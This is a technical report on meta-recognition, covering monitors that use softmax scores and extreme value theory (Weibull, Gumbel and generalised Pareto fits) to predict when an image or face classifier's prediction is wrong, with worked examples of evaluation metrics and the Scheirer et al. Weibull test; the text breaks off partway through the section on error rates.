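# Meta-recognition and extreme value theory: estimating when a classifier's prediction can be trusted

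## What a classifier's scores show, and what a second system can add

Meta-recognition is the use of one system, a monitor, to predict whether another system has recognised a given input correctly. The monitored system might match faces against a list of enrolled people or sort photographs into a thousand categories. The monitor bases its prediction on the scores that this system produces. The best-known monitors use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, minima and values beyond a high threshold. The theory is a natural fit because the score that decides a recognition is itself a maximum.

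Classifiers need a monitor because they always return an answer. A network trained on ten kinds of animal will label a picture of a teapot as one of those animals. According to *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), most methods assign inputs from classes absent in training to one of the training classes. Adding more classes does not solve this problem. Miller et al. (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, studied models that compare an image with a list of class names that a user supplies. Adding more and more names to the list made the models worse at both their ordinary task and handling unknown objects.

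### From an input to a score

A recognition system compares an input with every class it knows and returns a score for each. In biometrics, the input is called the *probe* and the enrolled classes form the *gallery*. Given one photograph, a face matcher with 500 people in its gallery returns 500 scores. If the person is enrolled, one of these is the match score and the other 499 are non-match scores; if not, all 500 are non-match scores. The matcher picks the person with the highest similarity (or the smallest distance), and it succeeds when the match score is the best of the 500. *Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) calls this rank-1 recognition. Image retrieval often uses a looser standard, rank-K, which only requires the right class to be among the top K.

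A neural network arrives at its scores in stages. Its layers turn the image into a vector of numbers, the deep features, and a final linear layer turns those into one logit per class, an unnormalised score $z_c$. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum over all $K$ known classes:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network classifies images as cats, dogs or foxes, and one image gets logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by $e^{10}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if 10 is subtracted from the original logits, giving −8, −9 and −10. An image that scores high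 on all three animals can therefore get the same probabilities as one that scores low on all three. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, softmax also can't assign any probability to "none of these".

Softmax discards the common level of the logits but keeps some information about their size. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 widens the gaps between them and raises the cat's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Doubling the length of a deep feature vector without changing its direction has the same effect if the final layer has no constant term. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) treats the lost level as useful information and compares softmax with MaxLogit, a rule that uses only the largest logit. With ordinary training on a small image benchmark, MaxLogit separated known from unknown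 inputs better. But on two large pre-trained networks that other researchers tested in 2024, the softmax probability mostly did better than the raw logit. One possible reason is that ordinary training optimises the softmax output, which does not depend on the common level, so training does not force that level to be informative.

The exponential causes a separate problem because it grows so quickly. Raising the cat's logit from 2 to 5, with the others unchanged, raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of networks' unjustified confidence to this rapid growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

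### Three reasons to distrust an answer

A network trained to recognize both wolves and huskies may label an ordinary image of a wolf as a husky, even though wolf is one of its classes. Such errors tend to occur near the border between two classes, and a second-highest score close to the highest often signals them.

If a network trained only on wolves and huskies is shown a fox, every answer it can give is wrong. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones, such as the fox. Out-of-distribution detection is a related task that looks for any departure from the training data, and the two tasks can require opposite decisions about the same input. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) give the example of their own system, which has to recognise objects in snow and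 fog. Those conditions are absent from the training data, but the system should still accept the objects because they belong to known classes.

Finally, someone may have designed the input to deceive the classifier. An attacker who can alter an image until the network returns a chosen class can also keep altering it until the scores look like those of a correct prediction. A monitor that uses those scores then relies on evidence the attacker has manipulated, which doesn't happen with ordinary errors or unknown inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel excluded deliberate attacks from their study and addressed them in separate work. Good results on misclassified or unknown inputs therefore don't show that a monitor can detect attacks.

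### Why one threshold does not fit every input

The simplest safeguard is to accept the answer if the top score exceeds a fixed threshold $t_0$ and reject it otherwise. Engineers usually set $t_0$ by trial, based on performance over many inputs. Scheirer and colleagues object that the same threshold then represents a different level of confidence for each input.

Suppose a face matcher scores similarity from 0 to 1 and accepts anything above 0.60. For one photograph, the top score is 0.65 and nobody else in the gallery scores above 0.30. For a second, a blurred picture of a rather average face, the top score is also 0.65, but the next three are 0.64, 0.63 and 0.61. The matcher accepts both, although the second photograph's top score is close to the runners-up. For a third photograph, the top score is 0.55 and no other score exceeds 0.20, so the matcher rejects what looks like a clear match.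 Non-match scores are distributed differently for each probe (the photograph being matched), and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this.

Something similar happens between classes in current networks. *GHOST* (2025) reports that as a system rejects more unknown inputs, its accuracy begins to differ greatly between known classes, so a single global setting can suit one class but be too strict for another.

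### The monitor

Scheirer and colleagues took the idea of a second system from psychology, where *metacognition* means knowledge of one's own thinking. Their example is a student who notices that she has more trouble with history than with mathematics and changes how she studies. Formally, $Y$ is a meta-recognition system for a recognition system $X$ if it receives information from $X$ about the state of recognition, analyses how well $X$ is performing, and adjusts the control information it sends back to $X$ accordingly. $Y$ may be a neural network, some other trained classifier or a statistical test.

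The return flow is what separates this from a mere confidence readout. When $Y$ predicts success, the system accepts the answer. When it predicts failure, there are several possible responses:

- reject the input, or ignore it;
- acquire more data, such as another photograph, and run the recognition again;
- combine the result with that of another recognition system;
- ask a human operator.

Predicting failure for each input is most useful when combining recognition systems. For example, a checkpoint that reads both faces and fingerprints can drop the face scores for a traveller whose face match is predicted to fail and keep them for everyone else.

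Research on neural networks mostly works with a narrower version. In the scheme of van den Bergh and colleagues, a postprocessor takes the outputs of a trained network and returns a class and an acceptance score. The system answers with the class if the score reaches a threshold, and with "unknown" otherwise. The network needs no retraining, but if known and unknown inputs produce overlapping deep features, no postprocessor can separate them. Most postprocessors also leave the predicted class unchanged, so they can withhold the answer for a misclassified wolf but can't correct it.

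### Image quality, and the first monitors that learned from scores

For a long time, the obvious way to predict failures in biometrics was to check the quality of the image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published influential studies supporting this approach. Scheirer and colleagues agree that very bad quality is generally an excellent predictor of failure, but they doubt that quality is a reliable predictor for other images.

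Earlier studies sorted images into quality bins and showed that the better bins had higher recognition rates. Scheirer, Bendale and Boult (2008), in *Predicting Biometric Facial Recognition Failure with Similarity Surfaces and Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that this average link does little to predict whether a given photograph will fail. They tested three quality measures and a combination of them on individual predictions, over 12,000 outdoor images taken in varied weather. All four curves crossed the plot's diagonal, which marks the performance of random guessing. Two predictors based on match scores did better, but the researchers had developed both themselves, and one also used image quality as an input, so the comparison is not entirely neutral.

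The 2010 paper also cites a study of the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006, a NIST evaluation of commercial algorithms. It summarizes the study as finding that images counted as low in quality because they were out of focus produced *better* match scores. The study itself gives more support to image quality as a predictor than this summary suggests. *Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance*, by Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, reports as its most important practical finding a strong connection between the performance of leading algorithms and a simple quality measure, the density of edges in the image. This effect was part of a larger interaction of four factors. Their preliminary slides from November 2007, *Preliminary Covariate Analysis Results for a Fusion of Three FRVT 2006 Algorithms*, list low values of a focus measure as good, and identify that measure as the one to work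 on indoors and the size of the query image as the one to work on outdoors. A measured property of the image can therefore predict performance rather well, but the values that predict good performance may be ones a photographer would consider poor, and which property matters changes with the setting. Phillips and Beveridge also argued in 2009 that finding a perfect quality measure for an algorithm would be equivalent to finding a perfect matching algorithm. If they are right, measuring quality offers no easy way around the original problem.

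The alternative was to examine the matcher's output. Li, Gao and Boult started this approach in 2005 by training AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, to recognise failure from match scores. Face matchers depend heavily on locating the eyes, so in the same year Riopka and Boult deliberately shifted the eye coordinates, recorded how the scores changed, and trained a neural network on the results. More than 90% of the network's predictions were correct.

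Scheirer, Bendale and Boult used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between labelled examples of successful and failed recognition. For each probe, they sorted the scores from best to worst and computed simple features from the top of the list. For most of the algorithms, they trained on 2,000 samples and tested on 1,000. The feature that worked best overall was the set of nine differences between the top score and each of the next nine. The gap between first and second place alone gave usable results in only two of the experiments, and differences measured from the second or third score did poorly. The useful information seems to be how the top score compares with the whole group behind it.

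These monitors worked, but each needed labelled failures and had to be trained for one algorithm and one installation. No one had explained why the top of the score list should be so informative. The 2010 paper offered an explanation, along with a test that needs no labelled failures. The test fits a Weibull distribution to the highest non-match scores of a single probe.

### The simplest monitor for a network, and how to measure it

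A network with softmax outputs already produces a score that can be used to monitor its predictions. This score is the probability of the predicted class, $\max_c y_c$, and a low value serves as a warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2016, and a decade later van den Bergh and colleagues still call it the de facto default. OpenMax, which brought extreme value theory into the softmax network, is more complex, so it needs to outperform MSP to be worth using.

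Judging how good a monitor is takes some care, and an invented example helps. It has eight inputs, four from known classes and four from unknown ones.

| Input | Class | Network's answer | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | right | 0.95 |
| B | known | right | 0.90 |
| C | unknown | – | 0.80 |
| D | known | wrong | 0.70 |
| E | known | right | 0.60 |
| F | unknown | – | 0.50 |
| G | unknown | – | 0.40 |
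| H | unknown | – | 0.30 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input gets a higher acceptance score than a random unknown one. The known input scores higher in all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs here except D against C and E against C, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random scoring would give about 0.5. The same calculation works for any two groups, and Hendrycks and Gimpel also use it to compare correctly classified inputs with misclassified ones.

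The baseline's AUROC was surprisingly high. For telling right answers from wrong ones, it was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Even for the noise that the digit classifier labelled with 91% confidence, the AUROC was 0.90, because the classifier's confidence on real digits was higher still. The probability is a poor estimate of how likely the network is to be right, but a decent way to rank inputs. It fails when unfamiliar inputs are similar to familiar ones. For example, a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text had an AUROC of 0.61 when tested against weblogs.

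AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. The digit classifier got only 1.7% of its test images wrong, and with so few errors to find, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 will raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct and was 0.48 for the digit classifier's errors.

AUROC has a further shortcoming in open-set recognition because it gives full credit for input D, a known input with the wrong label. **AUOSCR**, the area under the open-set classification rate curve, corrects this. The curve plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold varies. Only A, B and E can now win pairs, and they win 11 of the 16, giving 0.69. AUOSCR can never exceed the classifier's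 accuracy on known inputs, here 0.75, however good the monitor is.

Neither area tells an engineer where to put the threshold. Cruz and colleagues made this complaint the starting point for **operational open-set accuracy** (OOSA). One first picks the threshold $\theta^*$ that works best on validation data, made up of known inputs and a stand-in set of unknown ones, and then applies it unchanged to the test data:

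$$\text{OOSA} = \alpha \cdot \text{CCR}(\theta^*) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{URR}(\theta^*)$$

CCR is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, URR is the share of unknown inputs that it rejects, and $\alpha$ is usually the proportion of known inputs in the test set. If the threshold chosen in validation is 0.55, the system classifies A, B and E correctly and rejects F, G and H, for an OOSA of 6/8, or 0.75. If the chosen threshold is 0.45, the system also accepts F, and OOSA drops to 0.625 even though the scores are unchanged. Input D counts as a failure at any threshold, because OOSA does not count rejecting a misclassified known input as a success, even though doing so would spare the user a wrong answer. The right-versus-wrong AUROC should therefore be used instead to evaluate a monitor whose main job is to catch ordinary misclassifications.

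The choice of measure can change how methods rank. In one test by Cruz and colleagues, which used a large image network and photographs of places as the unknown inputs, a method called Nearest Neighbor Guidance scored higher than MSP on AUROC (0.85 to 0.83) but lower on OOSA (0.745 to 0.754). *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a newer postprocessor that uses deep features as well as logits, adopts OOSA as its main measure for the same reason an engineer would. How well OOSA's threshold works depends on how closely the stand-in unknowns used to set it resemble the real ones.

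A single OOSA figure can also hide how sensitive a method is to the choice of threshold. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) applied these methods to text classification with the language models BERT and GPT-2. On BERT, the methods scored almost the same, with an OOSA of 0.320 for MSP and 0.319 for both MaxLogit and COSTARR. But the accuracy of MSP fell steeply once the threshold went above 0.2, while that of MaxLogit held steady across the whole range. An engineer unsure of the validation data would therefore have good reason to prefer MaxLogit there.

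## Extreme value theory: the distribution of the largest scores

When a matcher compares a photograph with 100 strangers, one of the 100 non-match scores is still the largest. To decide whether a top score is too high to be a non-match, a monitor must estimate how high the largest of 100 non-match scores usually is.

If the scores are independent and each falls at or below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, then all $n$ of them do so with probability $F(x)^n$. Writing $M_n$ for the largest,

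$$P(M_n \le x) = F(x)^n$$

If 100 independent scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a 1% chance of exceeding 0.99, but the largest exceeds it with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634$. Meivar and Avidan (2026) use the same arithmetic for image search in *Web Scale on a Budget*. If a random wrong image outscores the right one with probability $x$, the right image ranks above all $N$ wrong ones with probability $(1-x)^N$.

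In practice, nobody knows $F$ exactly, and raising it to the power $n$ magnifies any error. If $F(0.99)$ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the chance that the largest score exceeds 0.99 would fall from 0.634 to 0.394. Extreme value theory avoids this problem by showing that, for large $n$, the largest value follows one of a few standard distributions, whatever the shape of $F$ outside its upper tail.

### Three possible limits

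Extreme value theory began with research on cotton. Leonard Tippett, who worked at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, noticed that the strength of a thread depends on its weakest fibres (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024, *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*). He and the statistician R. A. Fisher identified the possible limits in 1928. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Boris Gnedenko with the first rigorous proof that there are no others, published in 1943.

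Some rescaling is necessary before there is anything to describe. For any fixed $x$ with $F(x) < 1$, the probability $F(x)^n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the maximum simply drifts to the top of the range. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem therefore concerns $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$, where the constants $b_n$ and $a_n > 0$ correct for location and scale. If this quantity has a limiting distribution that does not collapse onto a single value, the limit is a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

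$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} > 0$$

Here $\mu$ is the location parameter, $\sigma > 0$ is the scale parameter, and $\xi$ is the shape parameter, also called the tail index. For $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\}$. Some publications and software reverse the sign of $\xi$; in this report, a negative value means a finite upper endpoint.

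| Tail index | Limit for maxima | Upper end of the limit | Scores that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi < 0$ | reversed Weibull | finite, at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$ | uniform, beta |
| $\xi = 0$ | Gumbel | none, light tail | normal, exponential, gamma, lognormal |
| $\xi > 0$ | Fréchet | none, heavy tail | Cauchy, Student's t, Pareto |

The largest of 2,000 scores is also the larger of two maxima, each taken over 1,000 scores. A limiting distribution must therefore keep its shape, apart from a shift and a stretch, when we take the maximum of several draws from it. Very few distributions do, which is why the list is so short. For example, the maximum of $n$ draws from the Gumbel distribution with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ has the distribution $\exp(-n e^{-x}) = \exp(-e^{-(x - \ln n)})$, which is the original curve moved right by $\ln n$.

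The theorem is conditional, and some distributions do not meet its condition. De Haan's *Introduction to Extreme Value Theory* (2012) and course notes from USC (2024) both list the Poisson and geometric distributions as having no extreme-value limit. These distributions produce whole numbers, and their jumps do not smooth out as $n$ grows. A matcher whose score is a count of matching points could have the same problem. Continuous distributions without a limit also exist, but Smith and Weissman describe them as hard to construct.

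### The Weibull distribution and its mirror image

For uniform scores the right constants are $b_n = 1$ and $a_n = 1/n$, and the limit comes straight from the definition of the exponential:

$$P\left(M_n \le 1 - \frac{t}{n}\right) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-t}$$

With $n = 100$ and $t = 1$, the limit gives a probability of $1 - e^{-1} = 0.632$ that the maximum exceeds 0.99; the exact probability is 0.634. With only ten scores and a threshold of 0.9, the exact probability is 0.651, so the approximation is already usable. The limiting distribution is the GEV with $\xi = -1$.

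The ordinary Weibull distribution describes minima. With shape $\kappa$, scale $\lambda$ and shift $\tau$, its distribution function is

$$W(x) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{x-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right\}, \qquad x \ge \tau$$

The ordinary Weibull distribution has a lower bound at $\tau$ and no upper bound. Maxima with a finite endpoint $x^*$ follow its mirror image, the reversed Weibull. The gap $x^* - M_n$ therefore follows an ordinary Weibull with shift 0, shape $\kappa = -1/\xi$ and scale $\lambda = -\sigma/\xi$. In the uniform example, the gap between the largest of 100 scores and 1 is approximately Weibull with shape 1 and scale 0.01.

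The choice between the ordinary and reversed Weibull depends on whether the recognition system reports distances or similarities. The ordinary Weibull suits the smallest of a set of distances, which lies near the lower bound of zero, while the reversed form suits the largest of a set of similarities, which lies near an upper bound. An ordinary Weibull has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't justify fitting one directly to large similarities.

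### Excesses over a threshold

Using the GEV directly requires a sample of maxima. The *block maxima* method produces this sample by splitting the data into blocks and keeping the largest value from each. For example, splitting 1,000 distances into 20 blocks of 50 yields 20 maxima. If two of the largest distances fall in the same block, the method discards one of them, while a block of small distances still contributes its maximum.

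The alternative keeps every value above a high threshold $u$ and models the excess, $y = x - u$. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, as $u$ approaches the upper end of the scores' range, the distribution of the excesses approaches the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad y > 0$$

The scale $\beta > 0$ depends on the threshold, and for $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $1 - e^{-y/\beta}$. For negative $\xi$, the excess cannot exceed $-\beta/\xi$. Smith and Weissman note that the excesses have a GPD limit exactly when the maxima have a GEV limit, and that $\xi$ is the same in both. For example, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the excesses over 0.9 are uniform between 0 and 0.1, which is exactly a GPD with $\xi = -1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

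Researchers building monitors have used both approaches. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) modelled the tails of distances between deep features. They preferred excesses because block-maxima fits are sensitive to the number and size of the blocks. In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) fit the GPD to a network's image reconstruction errors. Since the theorem is about large values, they flip the signs of the errors before modelling the lower tail.

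The threshold must be high enough for the limit to apply, but low enough that enough values remain above it. In theory, one keeps the top $k$ of $n$ values and lets $k$ grow with $n$ while the fraction $k/n$ shrinks to zero, but this gives little guidance on choosing $k$ for a fixed sample of, for example, 500 scores.

Meivar and Avidan provide unusually direct evidence that a GPD can describe non-match scores. Image-search benchmarks include up to 100 million irrelevant images, called distractors, and processing them all with one large network takes about 556 hours of GPU time. Meivar and Avidan compared each search query with a random 5% of the distractors and tried to predict the result for the full set. When the right image outscored every distractor in the sample, the chance of a distractor beating it would be estimated as zero by counting alone. They instead fitted a GPD to the highest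 distractor scores and extended it to the score of the right image, as hydrologists do when they estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

The measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right images rank near the top. Across five networks and three benchmarks, the GPD predictions came within about 0.01 of the full-scale result, while counting overestimated it by 0.037 to 0.068. The setting was favourable, though, because there were millions of distractors, and randomly drawn distractors are close to independent. An ordinary classifier has fewer classes, and they aren't chosen at random.

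### The portfolio argument

Scheirer and colleagues warn that lying in the tail is not enough to make scores suitable for extreme value theory, because the top values drawn from a distribution $D$ are still draws from $D$. They criticise earlier work on target detection for relying on intuition to justify applying the theory, and offer their own argument, which uses a term borrowed from finance.

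Scheirer and colleagues divide the gallery into *portfolios*, which are independent subsets of the known classes, and take the best score from each. Each of these scores is a maximum, so the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies if the portfolios are large enough. They then treat the highest scores in the whole list as the best of these maxima. If the top score is a true match, it should be an outlier under an extreme-value model of the non-match scores.

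That last identification is only approximate. If 500 people are randomly divided into 50 portfolios of ten, the 20 highest scores will come from about 17 different portfolios on average, so about three of them will not be the highest in their own portfolio, and about 33 portfolio maxima will fall outside the top 20. The GEV describes all 50 maxima, but the monitor fits the highest scores in the list, to which the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem applies. This theorem does not involve portfolios, and it also qualifies the warning about $D$. The highest values are still draws from $D$, but the upper tail of most continuous distributions looks more and more like a GPD as the threshold rises.

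A Weibull can still be a fair substitute for the GPD very close to a finite endpoint. Under the GPD, the probability of lying within a distance $t$ of the endpoint is proportional to $t^{\kappa}$. The Weibull probability $1 - \exp\{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\}$ is approximately $(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}$ for small $t$, so it has the same form. The two differ more farther from the endpoint, so the number of scores in the fit matters.

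Whichever theorem one uses, its conditions are hard to meet. Scheirer and colleagues state that there must be enough classes for the limit to be a good approximation. A hundred classes can be divided into ten portfolios of ten, which gives only ten maxima, each from a small group. A network with ten classes has very few scores to divide. Convergence can also be slow. For normally distributed scores, Smith and Weissman give the error of the Gumbel approximation as proportional to $1/\ln n$, so going from 500 classes to a million would only about halve it. Convergence is much faster for uniform scores because their tail is exactly a GPD.

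Independence is harder to defend. A photograph that resembles a husky also tends to resemble a wolf, so the two scores rise together. Suppose the 100 uniform scores came in 50 identical pairs. The average number of scores above 0.99 would still be one, but the chance of any exceeding it would drop from 0.634 to $1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$. In this example the limit changes only in scale, not in shape. In Meivar and Avidan's analysis of image search, the formula for the average rank of the right image likewise holds under any dependence, while $(1-x)^N$ requires independence.

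Scheirer and colleagues relax the requirement to *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the scores does not change their joint distribution. The limit is then at most a mixture of extreme-value distributions, and they cite a result that recovers the classic limit under a further mild condition. Exchangeability suits a gallery of strangers enrolled in no particular order better than a fixed list of wolf, husky and teapot, where swapping wolf with teapot changes which score is correlated with the husky's.

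They also assume that the scores for different classes share a common form of distribution, though its parameters may vary, and they call this assumption rather weak. Their argument depends heavily on it, however. Sagar and colleagues point out that the maximum of independent variables with *different* distributions need not follow any of the three limits. Suppose that, on pictures of wolves, 99 classes score between 0 and 0.5, while the husky class always scores between 0.5 and 1. The highest non-match score is then always the husky's, and its distribution can have any shape, no matter how many more classes that score below 0.5 are added. This example is exaggerated, but classifiers often do confuse an input with one particular rival class.

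### Do bounded scores lead to a Weibull?

Scheirer and colleagues argue that if the scores are bounded, the limiting distribution must be a Weibull, or a reversed Weibull for maxima, whatever distribution the non-match scores have. Most recognition scores are bounded, so this would settle the choice of model. For unbounded scores, they allow the full generalized extreme value (GEV) family.

The claim is too strong, because bounded scores rule out the Fréchet limit but leave both the Weibull and the Gumbel. A negative $\xi$ implies a finite endpoint and a positive $\xi$ implies an infinite one, but when $\xi = 0$ the endpoint "can be both" finite and infinite, in de Haan's words. One of de Haan's examples for $\xi = 0$ is a distribution with an upper endpoint of 0, where the probability of exceeding any negative $x$ is $e^{1/x}$. Smith and Weissman give a similar example for minima: lognormal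 values never fall below zero, yet their minima have a Gumbel limit.

A counterexample closer to neural networks starts from a logit $Z$ with a Gaussian distribution. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Z}}$$

which always lies below 1. With two classes, softmax does exactly this to the difference between the two logits. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{1-p} = 1 + e^{Z}$$

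Since $Z$ is Gaussian, $e^{Z}$ is lognormal, and $1/(1-p)$ is a lognormal variable plus 1.

Gnedenko's condition, which Smith and Weissman set out, decides whether maxima of $p$ can have a Weibull limit. The chance that $1/(1-p)$ exceeds $t$ must fall like a power of $t$, apart from factors that vary more slowly than any power. Put in terms of $p$, each halving of the distance from 1 must eventually divide the chance of getting that close by the same factor. For uniform scores, the factor is always 2. For a Gaussian logit with mean 0 and variance 1, it keeps growing:

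| Threshold for $p$ | Chance of exceeding it, $p$ uniform | Chance of exceeding it, Gaussian logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0140 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00162 |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.000124 |
| 0.9875 | 0.0125 | 0.0000062 |

The successive factors in the last column are roughly 9, 13 and 20. They do not approach a constant, because a lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. The maxima of $p$ therefore have no Weibull limit, even though $p$ is bounded.

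Their limit is the Gumbel. The maximum of $n$ Gaussian logits is approximately $b_n + a_n g$, where $g$ has a Gumbel distribution and $a_n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Near the endpoint, $1 - p$ is approximately $e^{-Z}$, so at the maximum it is about

$$e^{-b_n} e^{-a_n g} \approx e^{-b_n}(1 - a_n g)$$

This is a linear function of $g$. Over the narrow range in which the largest logits fall, the sigmoid only shifts and stretches the Gumbel distribution.

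Whether the scores have an extreme-value limit, and which one, depends on how they approach their bound. If the logit had a standard logistic distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian, $p$ would be exactly uniform and the Weibull limit would hold with shape 1. If the chance of a large logit fell only as a power of its size, $p$ would have no extreme-value limit. The same is true of any score that has a nonzero probability of equaling its maximum, as can happen when software rounds a softmax output to 1.

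A Weibull can still fit well. The maxima of normal variables have a Gumbel limit, but Fisher and Tippett found that a distribution with negative $\xi$ approximates them much better at finite $n$. Smith and Weissman give a formula for the best-matching $\xi$ at each sample size, an approach known as the penultimate approximation. This $\xi$ is about −0.13 for the largest of 100 standard normal values and about −0.04 for the largest of a million.

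For $p$ with a standard Gaussian logit, the same formula gives $\xi$ of about −0.44 for 100 scores and −0.24 for a million, which correspond to Weibull shapes of 2.3 and 4.2. These scores would therefore look like Weibull data at any realistic number of classes, even though their limit is Gumbel. A good Weibull fit cannot confirm the argument from boundedness, but it can still be useful when the proof of the Weibull limit fails. Smith and Weissman recommend fitting the full GEV and letting the data determine $\xi$, even when the eventual limit is Gumbel, whereas choosing a reversed Weibull in advance forces $\xi$ to be negative.

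## The Weibull test on the scores of a single input

Scheirer and colleagues chose the Weibull distribution in advance, and their test fits it separately to each probe's scores. The test can be written in five lines of pseudocode, and the user sets only a tail size and a threshold. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues published the journal version in August 2011.

### Why the test models failure

A probe has at most one match score, which is too few to estimate a distribution. Pooling match scores from many probes would help only if all probes shared the same match distribution, an assumption Scheirer and colleagues call dubious. For example, a sharp passport photograph and a blurred frame from a car park camera are unlikely to match the people they show equally well. Each probe has far more non-match scores, one for every person in the gallery it doesn't show.

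The test therefore models only the non-match scores. Its null hypothesis is that recognition failed, meaning that the top score came from the probe's non-match distribution. If the top score is too high to plausibly come from that distribution, the monitor rejects the hypothesis and predicts success. Otherwise it predicts failure. The hypothesis covers both a person who is not in the gallery and an enrolled person whose own entry scored lower than someone else's.

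The test predicts success when it finds evidence that the top score stands out. A prediction of failure means only that it did not find such evidence, so the test will also predict failure for a correct match with a modest lead.

Earlier researchers fitted binomial models to the non-match scores of a whole population. Scheirer and colleagues object that such models describe the bulk of the scores but fit the tails poorly, and that they do not model any particular probe well.

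### The algorithm, with numbers

For rank-1 recognition, the monitor works as follows:

1. Sort the scores and keep the $n$ highest, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$.
2. Set $s_1$ aside and fit a Weibull distribution $W$ to the other $n-1$.
3. Compute $W(s_1)$, the fitted probability that a non-match score is no higher than $s_1$.
4. Predict success if $W(s_1)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and failure otherwise.

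The published pseudocode has "Inv(W(s₁))" in the third step. An inverse distribution function turns a probability back into a score, so the comparison with $\delta$ makes sense only if the quantity compared is the ordinary distribution function, as above. For rank-K recognition, where up to $K$ of the top scores might be outliers, Scheirer and colleagues use cross-validation but do not describe the procedure in detail.

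Suppose the fit gives a shape of 2 and a scale of 0.1. The probability that a non-match score lies more than $x$ above the shift is then

$$1 - W = e^{-(x/0.1)^2}$$

A top score 0.35 above the shift has an upper-tail probability of $e^{-12.25}$, or about 5 in a million. At 0.45, the probability is $e^{-20.25}$, or about 1.6 in a billion. Scheirer and colleagues report that $\delta = 1 - 10^{-8}$ often works well. This threshold requires an upper-tail probability of at most 1 in 100 million, so only the second score passes. To pass, a score must be at least 0.429 above the shift. If the fit used 50 non-match scores, the largest of them would typically be only about 0.2 above it.

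None of the scores used to fit the curve are anywhere near as rare as 1 in 100 million, so the monitor relies on the curve far beyond the data. A small error in the fit can change the monitor's prediction. If the scale were 0.11 instead of 0.1, the upper-tail probability at 0.45 would rise from 1.6 in a billion to about 54 in a billion, and the monitor would predict failure.

Leaving the top score out of the fit helps when recognition has succeeded, because a true match would stretch the curve towards itself and so look less exceptional. When recognition has failed, the top score is a non-match score that belongs in the fit, and omitting it makes the curve slightly too narrow.

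The test also has a selection effect, because it is applied to the largest score. If 75 non-match scores follow the fitted curve exactly, the chance that the largest has an upper-tail probability below 1% is $1 - 0.99^{75} = 0.53$. A conventional 1% significance test would therefore predict success for about half of all failures, so $\delta$ has to be much closer to 1.

When the person in the input is enrolled but ranks second, their match score is among the scores that the monitor fits. This contamination helps, because a high second score widens the curve and makes the wrong top score look less exceptional, so the monitor is more likely to correctly predict failure.

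The shape of the fitted curve alone does not show whether recognition succeeded. Scheirer and colleagues plotted six curves from fingerprint matching, five from successes and one from a failure, and the failure's curve did not stand out in shape or position. The test also does not require a large gap between the top two scores. A lead of 0.05 may be decisive when the other scores lie within 0.01 of one another, but meaningless when they are widely spread.

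### Two ways to be wrong

The monitor can predict success when the top answer is wrong, or failure when it is right. Scheirer and colleagues measure the first error as a share of all recognition failures and the second as a share of all recognition successes:

$$\text{false success rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers predicted right}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

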